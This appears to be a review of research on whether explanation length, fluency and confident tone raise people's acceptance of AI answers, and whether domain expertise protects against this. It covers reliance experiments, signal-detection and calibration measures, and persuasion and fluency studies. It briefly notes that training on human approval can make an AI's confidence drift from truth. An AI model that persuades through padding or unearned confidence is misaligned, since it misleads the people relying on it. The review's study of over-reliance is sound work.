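# Explanation length, fluency and confident tone as trust cues for novice and expert evaluators of AI answers

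## What is being asked, and how trust in an AI answer is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually explain their answers, with anything from a few supporting facts to a full derivation. A person who cannot check an answer in any other way often has to judge it by its explanation. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have therefore studied whether people accept an answer more readily when its explanation is long, reads smoothly or sounds certain. They have also examined whether this happens with wrong answers as well as right ones, and whether knowledge of the subject protects against it.

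An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) included the question of whether the lungs or the skin have a higher percentage of water. The correct answer is the lungs, at about 83% compared with 64% for the skin. A chatbot could wrongly answer "the skin" in a short or a long version, both invented here. In the short version, it gives one line of explanation, that skin needs water to stay supple. In the long version, it first says it is sure, then describes the skin as the body's largest organ, explains that the deeper layers bind water, adds that dry skin can be a sign of dehydration, and repeats the answer. None of the added facts compares the skin with the lungs, so the long version gives readers no better reason to believe the answer. The issue is whether they believe it more anyway.

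Kim and colleagues ran a related comparison with 308 people, who saw some answers bare and others with a paragraph of explanation. When the answer was wrong, 78.2% of responses agreed with the bare version and 82.8% with the explained one. Average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with right answers rose too, from 67.2% to 78.2%. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.)

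This comparison does not isolate length or tone, because an explanation also adds facts, which can reveal an error. The wrong explanation that Kim and colleagues showed for the lungs question included the correct percentages, which contradicted its own answer. Across all the wrong answers with explanations, agreement was 69.7% where the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% where it did not. A long explanation can therefore help a reader if the extra text contains something to check and the reader checks it.

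A *surface cue* is a feature of how an explanation is written, such as its length, fluency or tone, that can change without affecting whether the answer is right. *Fluency* is how easily a text is read and processed. Some models also produce a *reasoning trace*, intermediate text that comes before the answer. A *reasoning display* is whatever reasoning the interface shows beside the answer, which may be the trace itself, a summary of it, or an explanation written afterwards. None of these necessarily describes how the model arrived at its answer.

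### Trust, confidence and acceptance

*Acceptance* means judging an AI answer correct or adopting it as one's own. Accepting a wrong answer is *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*. Researchers can count these behaviours, whereas trust is usually self-reported. *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a 2022 paper on explainable AI, follows the older distinction between trust as an attitude, which can be measured with a questionnaire, and reliance as a behaviour, which researchers must observe.

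People's stated trust in AI can be at odds with how much they rely on it. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI invents things and is bad at mathematics, but said they relied on it heavily because it was available at two in the morning, when no human expert was. Someone could also rate a chatbot as highly trustworthy and still double-check every figure.

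Stated confidence does not measure the same thing as agreement with the AI. Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of adding clickable sources to answers without explanations. When the answer was wrong, adding sources reduced agreement from 78.2% to 68.2% but raised confidence from 4.92 to 5.43. The researchers asked people how confident they were in their own final answer, and someone who has just caught the AI in a mistake may feel very confident. A researcher who had recorded only confidence could easily have concluded that sources made over-reliance worse.

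Much of the literature measures trust with questionnaires, which are a weaker measure than behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that only about 26% of the studies it covered used behavioural measures, and *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) lists several studies in which questionnaires and behaviour disagreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured behaviour and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. So a finding that long explanations make an AI seem more trustworthy is only indirect evidence that they cause over-reliance.

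Acceptance is an imperfect measure of trust because people may already agree with the AI's answer. Someone who already believed that skin holds more water will agree with a chatbot that says so, however it words the answer. To deal with this, most experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. Researchers can then look only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

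Under that stricter count, people can seem reluctant to change their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. People can therefore rely on AI too little as well as too much, and measured over-reliance depends partly on whether they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

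### Three meanings of expertise

Studies that compare "experts" with "novices" may be comparing quite different things.

Expertise here mainly means the ability to check the answer. A *domain expert* knows enough about the subject to do so, and a *novice* does not. Berger and colleagues measured this ability directly in five of their datasets by sorting people into low, middle and high performers according to their accuracy without AI. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to Indian engineering-entrance problems, reasoning that they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. They also asked participants, for each problem, whether they knew the answer at once, might work it out with more time, or could not solve it. That question is useful because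 a chemist may be an expert on one problem and a novice on the next.

Self-rated expertise is a person's opinion of their own knowledge. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, use "experts" for people who rated their own expertise in personal finance highly, and note that the word implies no professional standing. Their experiment suggests that this self-image itself affects whether people accept advice. When an AI sometimes withheld advice, people who thought themselves knowledgeable accepted its advice more, while those who did not tended to accept it less. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found no good evidence that self-rated experts judge answers any better than others.

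Familiarity with AI is different from knowledge of the subject. A programmer who uses chatbots all day is still a novice when the question is about drug doses. Familiarity might make a person warier of a confident tone, or it might make them complacent. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) sensibly measured it separately from subject knowledge in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Raees and Papangelis combined domain users and AI users into a single category when they sorted their 22 studies. Only two studies fell into that category, and the other 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers.

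If domain experts are less affected by surface cues, there are two possible reasons. One is *dilution*, in which the cue keeps its usual weight but has little effect because the expert has stronger evidence. The other is *discounting*, in which the expert gives the cue less weight because they regard it as poor evidence. When experts cannot check an answer, they are as susceptible to the cue as anyone else unless they discount it.

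### Accepting more answers and judging them better

*Discrimination* is how well a person's judgments separate right answers from wrong ones. Changing how answers are displayed can greatly increase acceptance while barely changing discrimination.

In an invented example, a reader who sees short explanations accepts 60% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. With longer explanations, the same reader accepts 75% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones.

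| Invented example | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 65% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.13 | −0.53 |
| Correct judgments per 100 answers, if 80 are right | 58 | 67 |
| Correct judgments per 100 answers, if 20 are right | 52 | 43 |

The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (read "d-prime"), from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling a signal from noise. Suppose that every answer leaves the reader with an impression of how convincing it is. Right answers leave a somewhat stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves set slightly apart. The reader accepts whatever passes some threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and a value of zero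 means that the reader cannot tell right from wrong at all. Berger and colleagues apply the standard formulas to AI advice:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers that the reader accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.60) is about 0.25. With short explanations, d′ is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. With long ones, it is 0.67 − 0.39, or about 0.29 when calculated from unrounded values. The second quantity, c, is the response bias, or the reader's general readiness to accept answers, and a negative value means the reader leans towards accepting. In the example, lengthening the explanations changes the bias a lot but barely changes discrimination, which d′ measures.

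Whether this shift helps depends on how often the AI is right. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a reader given short explanations accepts 48 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 58 correct judgments. With long explanations, the reader accepts 60 right answers and rejects 7 wrong ones, for a total of 67. If only 20 answers are right, long explanations instead reduce correct judgments from 52 to 43. Because acceptance rises by 15 points for both right and wrong answers, the gains and losses cancel out when exactly half the answers are right.

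Counting correct judgments also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. In the case with 80 right answers, the longer explanations lead the reader to accept 12 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than four times the damage of rejecting a right one, as it might when the question is about a drug dose, the reader is worse off even though the AI is usually right.

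Something close to this happened when Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. The barest display gave only the AI's verdict. The fullest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with a written explanation for each verdict. People with the fullest display followed right advice 77.4% of the time, against 67.8% with the barest. They also overrode wrong advice less often, 35.4% of the time against 43.8%, although the differences on wrong advice across the experiment's four displays were not statistically significant. Correct decisions went up from 61.8% to 66.9%. Had the AI been right on only a quarter of the listings, the same rates of acceptance would have given about 50% correct decisions with the barest display and 46% with the fullest. (Real people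 might have noticed that such an AI was poor and followed it less.)

The share of right answers in an experiment therefore affects its result. Palod and colleagues made half of their AI answers wrong, arguing that with a nearly perfect AI, people who accept everything would look like good judges. Kim and colleagues also made half of theirs wrong. An even split is a reasonable way to test whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because an equal rise in the acceptance rates for both leaves accuracy unchanged. But it is a poor guide to how many mistakes people make with an AI that is right far more often.

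The shift is hard to see in some measures, such as the "false trust" that Palod and colleagues report, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the invented example with 80 right answers, false trust rises only from 17% to 18%, although the share of wrong answers the reader accepts rises from 50% to 65%. Judging whether an explanation informed people or merely persuaded them requires the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers.

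### Measuring stated confidence

Some experiments ask readers for the probability that an answer is right instead of a yes or no. *Calibration* is how closely these probabilities match the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated reader gives each answer in a batch a 70% probability, about 70% of them will be right.

Expected calibration error puts a number on the mismatch. The researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that is right, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

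ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum is over all bins. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 50 answers and 60% confident in each of another 50, and 30 answers in each batch are right. The gap is 30 points for the first batch and zero for the second, so the error is 0.15.

The area under the curve measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

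AUC = (number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence) / (number of right answers × number of wrong answers)

Ties usually count as half a pair. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The reader in the last example scores 0.5, because the answers they gave 90% confidence were right no more often than the answers they gave 60%.

If longer explanations add ten points to a reader's confidence in every answer, the area under the curve stays the same because the order of the answers does not change. The calibration error rises if the reader was too confident throughout, and falls if the reader was underconfident by ten points or more.

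## Why readers might treat length, fluency or confidence as signs of truth

Psychologists studied why people believe long, fluent or confident messages decades before chatbots existed. In most of their experiments, people read opinions, forecasts or trivia statements rather than worked answers, so the results apply to AI explanations only by analogy. Still, the theories behind the experiments make fairly definite predictions about which readers these cues will sway.

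### Careful reading and shortcuts

The *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, distinguishes two routes to persuasion. People take the central route, thinking through the arguments, when they care enough to do so and are able to. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and go by something simpler, such as who is speaking. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied how much a message mattered to its readers, how good its arguments were and how expert its source was. Readers' attitudes depended mainly on the arguments when the topic mattered to them, and mainly on the source's expertise when it did not.

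In this research, a "strong" argument can be wrong. Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, a definition that *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) examines critically. So someone who reads an AI's explanation carefully may still accept a wrong answer if the explanation seems plausible after they have thought it through as well as they can.

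Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished working through a message's content from applying simple rules learned from experience, such as that experts' statements are usually true. The rules save effort but are less reliable. A reader who uses them will accept some conclusions they would have rejected on closer reading, and reject some they should have accepted. Chaiken expected people to work through the content when they had a reason to want an accurate opinion.

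To test this, Chaiken gave 207 students an interview with a university administrator, who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. The administrator gave two arguments or six, and came across as likable or unlikable. Among students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, six arguments were more persuasive than two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Likability did affect students who expected to discuss something else, but the number of arguments did not.

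Extra arguments persuaded readers who were paying attention. But when Petty and Cacioppo varied both the number and the quality of arguments in 1984, readers who seemed to be following simple rules also agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Both results make sense, because extra arguments give careful readers more to think about and make the case seem stronger to careless ones. To find out whether length itself persuades, researchers have to keep the arguments the same and change only the number of words.

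### Length and knowledge of the subject

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, did this and also compared readers who knew more about the subject with those who knew less. They gave 120 students two minutes to list facts and beliefs about preserving the environment, and two more to list things they had done about it. Students who listed fewer than four items in total counted as having little to draw on, and those who listed more than six as having a lot.

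One to two weeks later, the students read an invented interview in which a biology graduate student said he did not favour preservation very strongly and gave three reasons. The reasons were either strong, citing evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, citing people such as a friend's father on the board of a car company. The long versions of the arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about half that. The long versions had more detail but gave essentially the same information, and test readers had rated the two versions as similarly strong and easy to understand.

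The students then gave their own opinion on a 15-point scale, where a higher number meant less support for preservation and therefore more persuasion. Before the interview the average was 2.18. These are the averages afterwards, adjusted for each student's earlier opinion:

| What the reader could recall about the subject | Strong, short | Strong, long | Weak, short | Weak, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
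| Little | 3.59 | 4.92 | 4.21 | 5.86 |
| A moderate amount | 4.08 | 4.65 | 3.63 | 3.46 |
| A lot | 3.95 | 4.01 | 2.76 | 2.93 |

Among students with little relevant knowledge, the long interviews shifted opinion by about 1.5 points more than the short ones, a significant difference. Among knowledgeable students, the gap was about 0.1 points. Strong arguments persuaded the knowledgeable students more than weak ones did, while the less knowledgeable students, if anything, found the weak arguments more persuasive.

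The theories predict this result, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. Wood and colleagues tested whether the effect of length depended on knowledge, and the result was not statistically significant. Even if the effect did not depend on knowledge, a pattern at least this pronounced would turn up by chance about one time in six. A narrower test, for a steady decline in the effect as knowledge rose, came closer to significance but did not reach it. Each number in the table is based on only 8 to 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference or exaggerated one.

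The students at the top of the scale may also not have been experts. The scale counted both their past actions and their beliefs, and the actions predicted their opinions better. Someone who recycled and went on marches would have scored highly without knowing much ecology. In a pretest, students who scored higher also cared more about the issue. Wood and colleagues argue that caring matters mainly because it gives people more to recall, and note that students' scores on an unrelated topic did not predict how far the interview moved them. Even so, the experiment concerned an opinion most students already held, and none of them could have looked up whether the interview was right.

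### Ease of reading

Fluency affects judgments of truth even when it is unrelated to a statement's content. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colours that stood out clearly and others in paler colours that were harder to read. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.49 for having come across a statement before.

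Repetition, rhyme and coherent text all make reading easier, and people are bad at telling where the ease comes from. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the print font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent as other influences on how easily people take something in.

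Longer writing is not necessarily more fluent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, took excerpts from applications to study English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest thesaurus synonym. Students rated the originals 0.67 and the altered versions −2.1 on a scale from −7 (certain to reject) to 7 (certain to admit). In another experiment, replacing the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones made readers think its author more intelligent.

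The individual experiments are less reliable than the general pattern. Oppenheimer reports the effect of long words on admission ratings as significant at the 5% level, but the test statistic in the paper gives a p-value of about 0.09. The experiments also measured what readers thought of the author, not whether they believed the text.

Oppenheimer also printed an application on a printer that was running out of toner. The page was hard to read, but the reason was obvious. The 27 students who took part rated the author as more intelligent when the print was faint (5.0 on a seven-point scale) than when it was normal (4.0). They seem to have overcorrected for the bad printing. People can therefore discount a cue when they see that it is irrelevant, though they may not discount it by the right amount.

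### Confidence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, proposed that people use a *confidence heuristic*, assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. They asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident, who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. According to Wake Forest University (2001), the advisers rated 24 stocks, and two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

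Confidence can make a speaker less credible if they turn out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses in a legal case. In one experiment, as the British Psychological Society describes it, people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people presume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they have evidence about how well the two match.

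An adviser's confidence can sway people when they have no easy way to check the adviser's accuracy. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with an adviser's estimate to help them. When people never found out whether the adviser was right, they moved on average 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference. When people learned the true weight after every photograph, they rated confident advisers who were wrong as the least credible. However, how far they moved their own estimates depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence had no significant effect.

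Among participants who could pay for feedback on the adviser's accuracy, 53% bought it at least once when the adviser was unconfident, compared with 35% when the adviser was confident. This matters for AI answers because someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not find out for months, if ever, whether the answer was right. A confident tone could both persuade them and make them less likely to look the rule up.

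Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seemed very predictable. They presumably think that a real expert would know how uncertain forecasts are.

### When a cue deserves some weight

Using a surface cue can be reasonable. Suppose that 60% of an AI's right answers are long, compared with 50% of its wrong answers. A long answer is then slightly more likely to be right than a short one, and a reader with no other evidence should take length into account.

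The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

odds after seeing the length = odds before × (share of right answers that are long) / (share of wrong answers that are long)

For a long answer, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2. A novice who starts at 50% has odds of 1, which become 1.2, or a probability of about 55%. If the answer is short, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, and the probability falls to about 44%. A novice who gave the cue too much weight, for example by multiplying the odds by 3 for a long answer, would be 75% confident when they should be about 55% confident.

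How much weight readers should give an answer's length depends on the AI that wrote it. If the AI's wrong answers are as long as its right ones, readers should ignore length, and if its wrong answers are longer, they should treat length as a sign that an answer is wrong.

Reber and Unkelbach make a similar calculation for fluency. They assume that true and false statements become equally fluent once a person has come across them. Fluent statements are then true as often as the statements that person comes across, so accepting fluent statements beats guessing if more than half of them are true. If 90% are true and a person accepts 60% of the fluent ones, they will judge 58% of the fluent ones correctly.

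Reber and Unkelbach's argument gives less reason to trust fluency than it may seem to. If true and false statements are equally fluent, fluency cannot separate them, and the argument rests entirely on the assumption that most statements are true. Reber and Unkelbach suggest that false statements may in practice be a little less fluent, because they fit less well with other things people know. But if an AI writes its right and wrong answers equally smoothly, the smoothness gives a reader no reason to trust one answer over another.

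Whether readers should trust a speaker's confidence depends on how the speaker learned to be confident. Gruning and Krueger point out that confidence tends to track accuracy in settings with good feedback, but is uninformative where feedback is noisy, late or hard to obtain. Training an AI model on human approval can also break the link between confidence and truth.

Readers can learn to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood, at least in a laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which people first saw a series of statements where all the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards, they were more inclined to believe new statements that were hard to read. But Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency*, found it harder to teach people that fluency meant falsehood when the fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast.

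### Dilution, discounting and reluctance

Suppose an expert checks the same AI's answer, and the result multiplies the odds that it is correct by 10. The expert goes from 50% to about 91%. If the answer is also long, the odds rise from 10 to 12 and the probability to about 92%. The expert has given length the same weight as the novice did, but it raises the expert's probability by just over one percentage point instead of nearly five. This dilution makes the expert look immune to the effect of length.

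The idea fits Kruglanski and Thompson's (1999) objection to the two-route theories. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, they argue that people treat arguments and cues in the same basic way, as evidence to which they apply an if-then rule. On that view, experts need only more evidence, not a different way of thinking, to resist a long explanation.

An expert who discounts length would multiply the odds by less than 1.2, perhaps because they have seen many long answers that were wrong. Discounting can also be correct when the expert has already verified the facts. If long answers are right more often only because they contain more correct facts, that expert learns nothing more from length and should ignore it.

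Experts may also be reluctant to take advice. Someone who distrusts AI, or prefers their own judgment, will accept fewer answers of every kind. Even if length makes them more confident in an answer, they may still not be confident enough to accept it.

The table gives the probability each kind of reader would assign to a right answer. The discounting expert ignores length, and the reluctant expert divides the odds that anything an AI says is right by four.

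| Invented example | Can check, short answer | Can check, long answer | Cannot check, short answer | Cannot check, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | – | – | 44% | 55% |
| Expert, dilution only | 89% | 92% | 44% | 55% |
| Expert who discounts length | 91% | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| Reluctant expert | 67% | 75% | 17% | 23% |

If these readers accept any answer they think is more likely right than wrong, all three experts accept both the short and long versions when they can check them. An experiment that recorded only acceptance would find no effect of length on any of the experts and could not show why. On questions they cannot check, the expert who relied on dilution rejects the short answer and accepts the long one, as the novice does. The reluctant expert rejects both, and so still appears unaffected by length.

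To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need the same people to estimate the probability that an answer is right, both on questions they can check and on questions they can't, with long and short versions of right and wrong answers. They could then compare the odds people give the long and short versions. In the table, the odds for the long answer are 1.5 times the odds for the short one for everyone except the expert who discounts length. Researchers could also give novices a reliable way to check answers. If dilution is the explanation, length should then matter less to them too, even though nobody has taught them to distrust it.

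Wood and colleagues did not collect data of this kind, but one of their results points towards dilution. When asked how expert the person in the interview seemed, knowledgeable students rated him higher when his arguments were long than when they were short (11.67 versus 10.08 for strong arguments, and 9.13 versus 6.30 for weak ones). So length did impress them, even though it hardly changed their opinions. Less knowledgeable students gave almost identical ratings to the long and short versions, although the difference between the groups was not significant. Reluctance may also have played a part, since the knowledgeable students changed their opinions less overall and wrote down more objections.

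### Why experts might be more susceptible

Everything so far suggests that experts will be swayed less than novices, or at worst equally. There are also reasons to expect the opposite.

Experts may overestimate their own ability to check answers. Goodman-Delahunty (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, found that lawyers were overconfident about the outcomes of their cases, and that those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to think of reasons why they might fall short did not help. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that people's certainty that they know the truth increases with age. If an expert starts at even odds and believes their check multiplies the odds by 10 when it only doubles them, they will be 91% confident in an answer that deserves 67%. This can happen however the answer is written, and it can also lead experts to reject right answers.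 But if they only skim the explanation for anything that looks wrong, it could pass because it is fluent, and the check would then not reduce fluency's influence on their judgment.

Experts may also be in a hurry, and their knowledge protects them only if they use it. Chaiken expected people to fall back on simple rules when saving effort mattered more to them than accuracy. A radiologist with forty scans to read has more reason to do so than a student in an experiment. Participants in the study by Sah and colleagues were less willing to pay to check a confident adviser, and experts may likewise be less willing to spend time checking a confident answer. If they skip the check, they will judge the answer much as a novice would.

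Fluency also depends on the reader. Oppenheimer notes that specialists would find their own jargon much easier to read than outsiders do, and might take its absence as a sign that the writer does not belong to the field. An answer full of clinical abbreviations could reassure a doctor but put off a patient. Experiments that add irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of behaviour raise the same issue, because the added words are most familiar to neuroscientists. An experimenter who used only one style of explanation could therefore find experts either more or less susceptible to fluency than novices, depending on whose vocabulary the explanations used.

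## Experiments with human-written explanations: laypeople, students and experts

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiments with irrelevant neuroscience. The researchers paired each of 18 psychology findings with a good explanation, which gave a reason for the finding, and a circular one, which only restated it. Each explanation also had a version with added neuroscience that contributed nothing to the argument. Participants rated how satisfying they found the explanations on a scale from −3 to +3.

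One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one was that people make more mistakes judging what others know than judging what they know themselves. The neuroscience versions of both explanations added that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

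Novices (81), students in a cognitive neuroscience class (22) and neuroscience experts (48) took part in separate experiments. According to Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, all three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. Adding neuroscience to circular explanations raised the novices' and students' ratings of them, but not the experts'. The experts also found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

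The students knew something about the brain, yet they responded to the neuroscience more strongly than the novices did (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015, *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*). A little knowledge of a subject might therefore make its vocabulary more impressive. But there were only 22 students, and each saw explanations both with and without neuroscience, whereas each novice saw only one kind. Neuroscience tends to have a larger effect when people can compare the two.

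The expert group was small too. Each expert saw only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it, so an even split would have put just 24 people in each condition. The lack of an effect on circular explanations is therefore weak evidence that experts are immune. The drop in their ratings of good explanations is more informative, because dilution would not lower a rating. The experts seem to have rated these explanations lower because of the neuroscience, presumably since they could see that it explained nothing.

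### Length, extra causes and empty reasons

In the 2008 experiments, the explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without, so readers might have liked them for their length. To test this, Weisberg and colleagues made long and short versions of the explanations for four of the findings. They padded the explanations without neuroscience with wording about psychology and trimmed the ones with neuroscience. The raters were 204 students and 177 online workers, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 322.

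| What differed | Average rating | Average rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Good: 0.58 | Circular: −0.13 | 0.71 |
| Neuroscience | Present: 0.34 | Absent: 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Length | Long: 0.34 | Short: 0.12 | 0.22 |

Padding an explanation and adding neuroscience to it each made it more satisfying, separately and by about the same amount, so length does not explain away the appeal of neuroscience. In the statistical model that best fitted the ratings, length had the same effect on good and circular explanations. Padding therefore seems to have raised ratings for both without making people noticeably better or worse at telling them apart.

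The effect of length was about an eighth of a standard deviation, close to what Reber and Schwarz found for easily visible print. When Weisberg and colleagues analysed the four findings separately, length had a significant effect for only one. Women rated long explanations at 0.38 and short ones at −0.03, while men rated long ones at 0.27 and short ones at 0.33. The researchers had not expected this difference between women and men and could not explain it.

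They then showed 260 people a good and a circular explanation side by side and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People chose the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did. One person wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". An irrelevant feature can therefore make it harder to tell good explanations from bad ones if it appears more often in the bad ones. The students accounted for most of this result, since the online workers did not do significantly worse when only the circular explanation contained neuroscience than when neither did.

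In another experiment, Weisberg and colleagues compared plain wording such as "brain scans" with technical wording such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Ratings did not differ, so mentioning the brain seems to have mattered more than the jargon.

People like other additions as well. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) cites evidence from Zemla, Sloman and colleagues that people prefer explanations with more causes, and from Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo that they prefer explanations that include an empty label. The classic example of such a label is from a Molière play in which a would-be doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep.

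It can be reasonable to prefer explanations that name more causes, since many events have several. But each added cause might be false, so an explanation that names three causes is less likely to be entirely right than one that names only the first of them.

In a well-known study of empty reasons, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information. When the experimenter had 20 pages, only 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, compared with 42% for the real reason.

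This experiment is weak evidence about belief. Letting a stranger copy five pages is almost no trouble, and people can agree to it without believing anything in particular. The groups asked about five pages had only 15 or 16 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% amounts to five more people saying yes. When the favour was larger, the empty reason no longer made people more likely to agree.

### What later experiments found

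*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) describes another influential experiment from 2008, in which students judged brain research more credible when a picture of a brain accompanied it. Weisberg and colleagues list four later studies that failed to reproduce this result. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (Farah and Hook, 2013) reviews the evidence and finds little support for the idea that brain images are unusually persuasive. Farah and Hook also point out that a brain image can convey information, and readers then have good reason to find it persuasive.

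Scurich and Shniderman's experiments suggest that people's existing opinions strongly affect how they rate scientific evidence. Participants read about an invented brain-scan study on the death penalty or abortion, and rated the science more highly when its conclusion matched what they already believed. Every version of the article included neuroscience, so the experiments cannot show whether including it made the article more persuasive.

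The effect of neuroscience in text has held up better than that of images. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with 13,800 participants in all, that found a mild effect on laypeople. The evidence is less clear for other sciences. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* that irrelevant material from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological, also raised ratings. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce this in three experiments, even though some of their materials were identical to the originals. They suggest that the effect is weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time.

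Väth and colleagues repeated the neuroscience experiment in a classroom and online. In classes held between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Average rating by students | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

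These undergraduates reacted much as the experts had in 2008. Adding neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and hardly affected the circular one. But the students rated only one of the 18 findings, and the researchers did not test the differences for significance. Results also varied so much from year to year that the pattern became clear only after about 400 students took part. The 2019 class had 48 students, the same number as the 2008 expert group.

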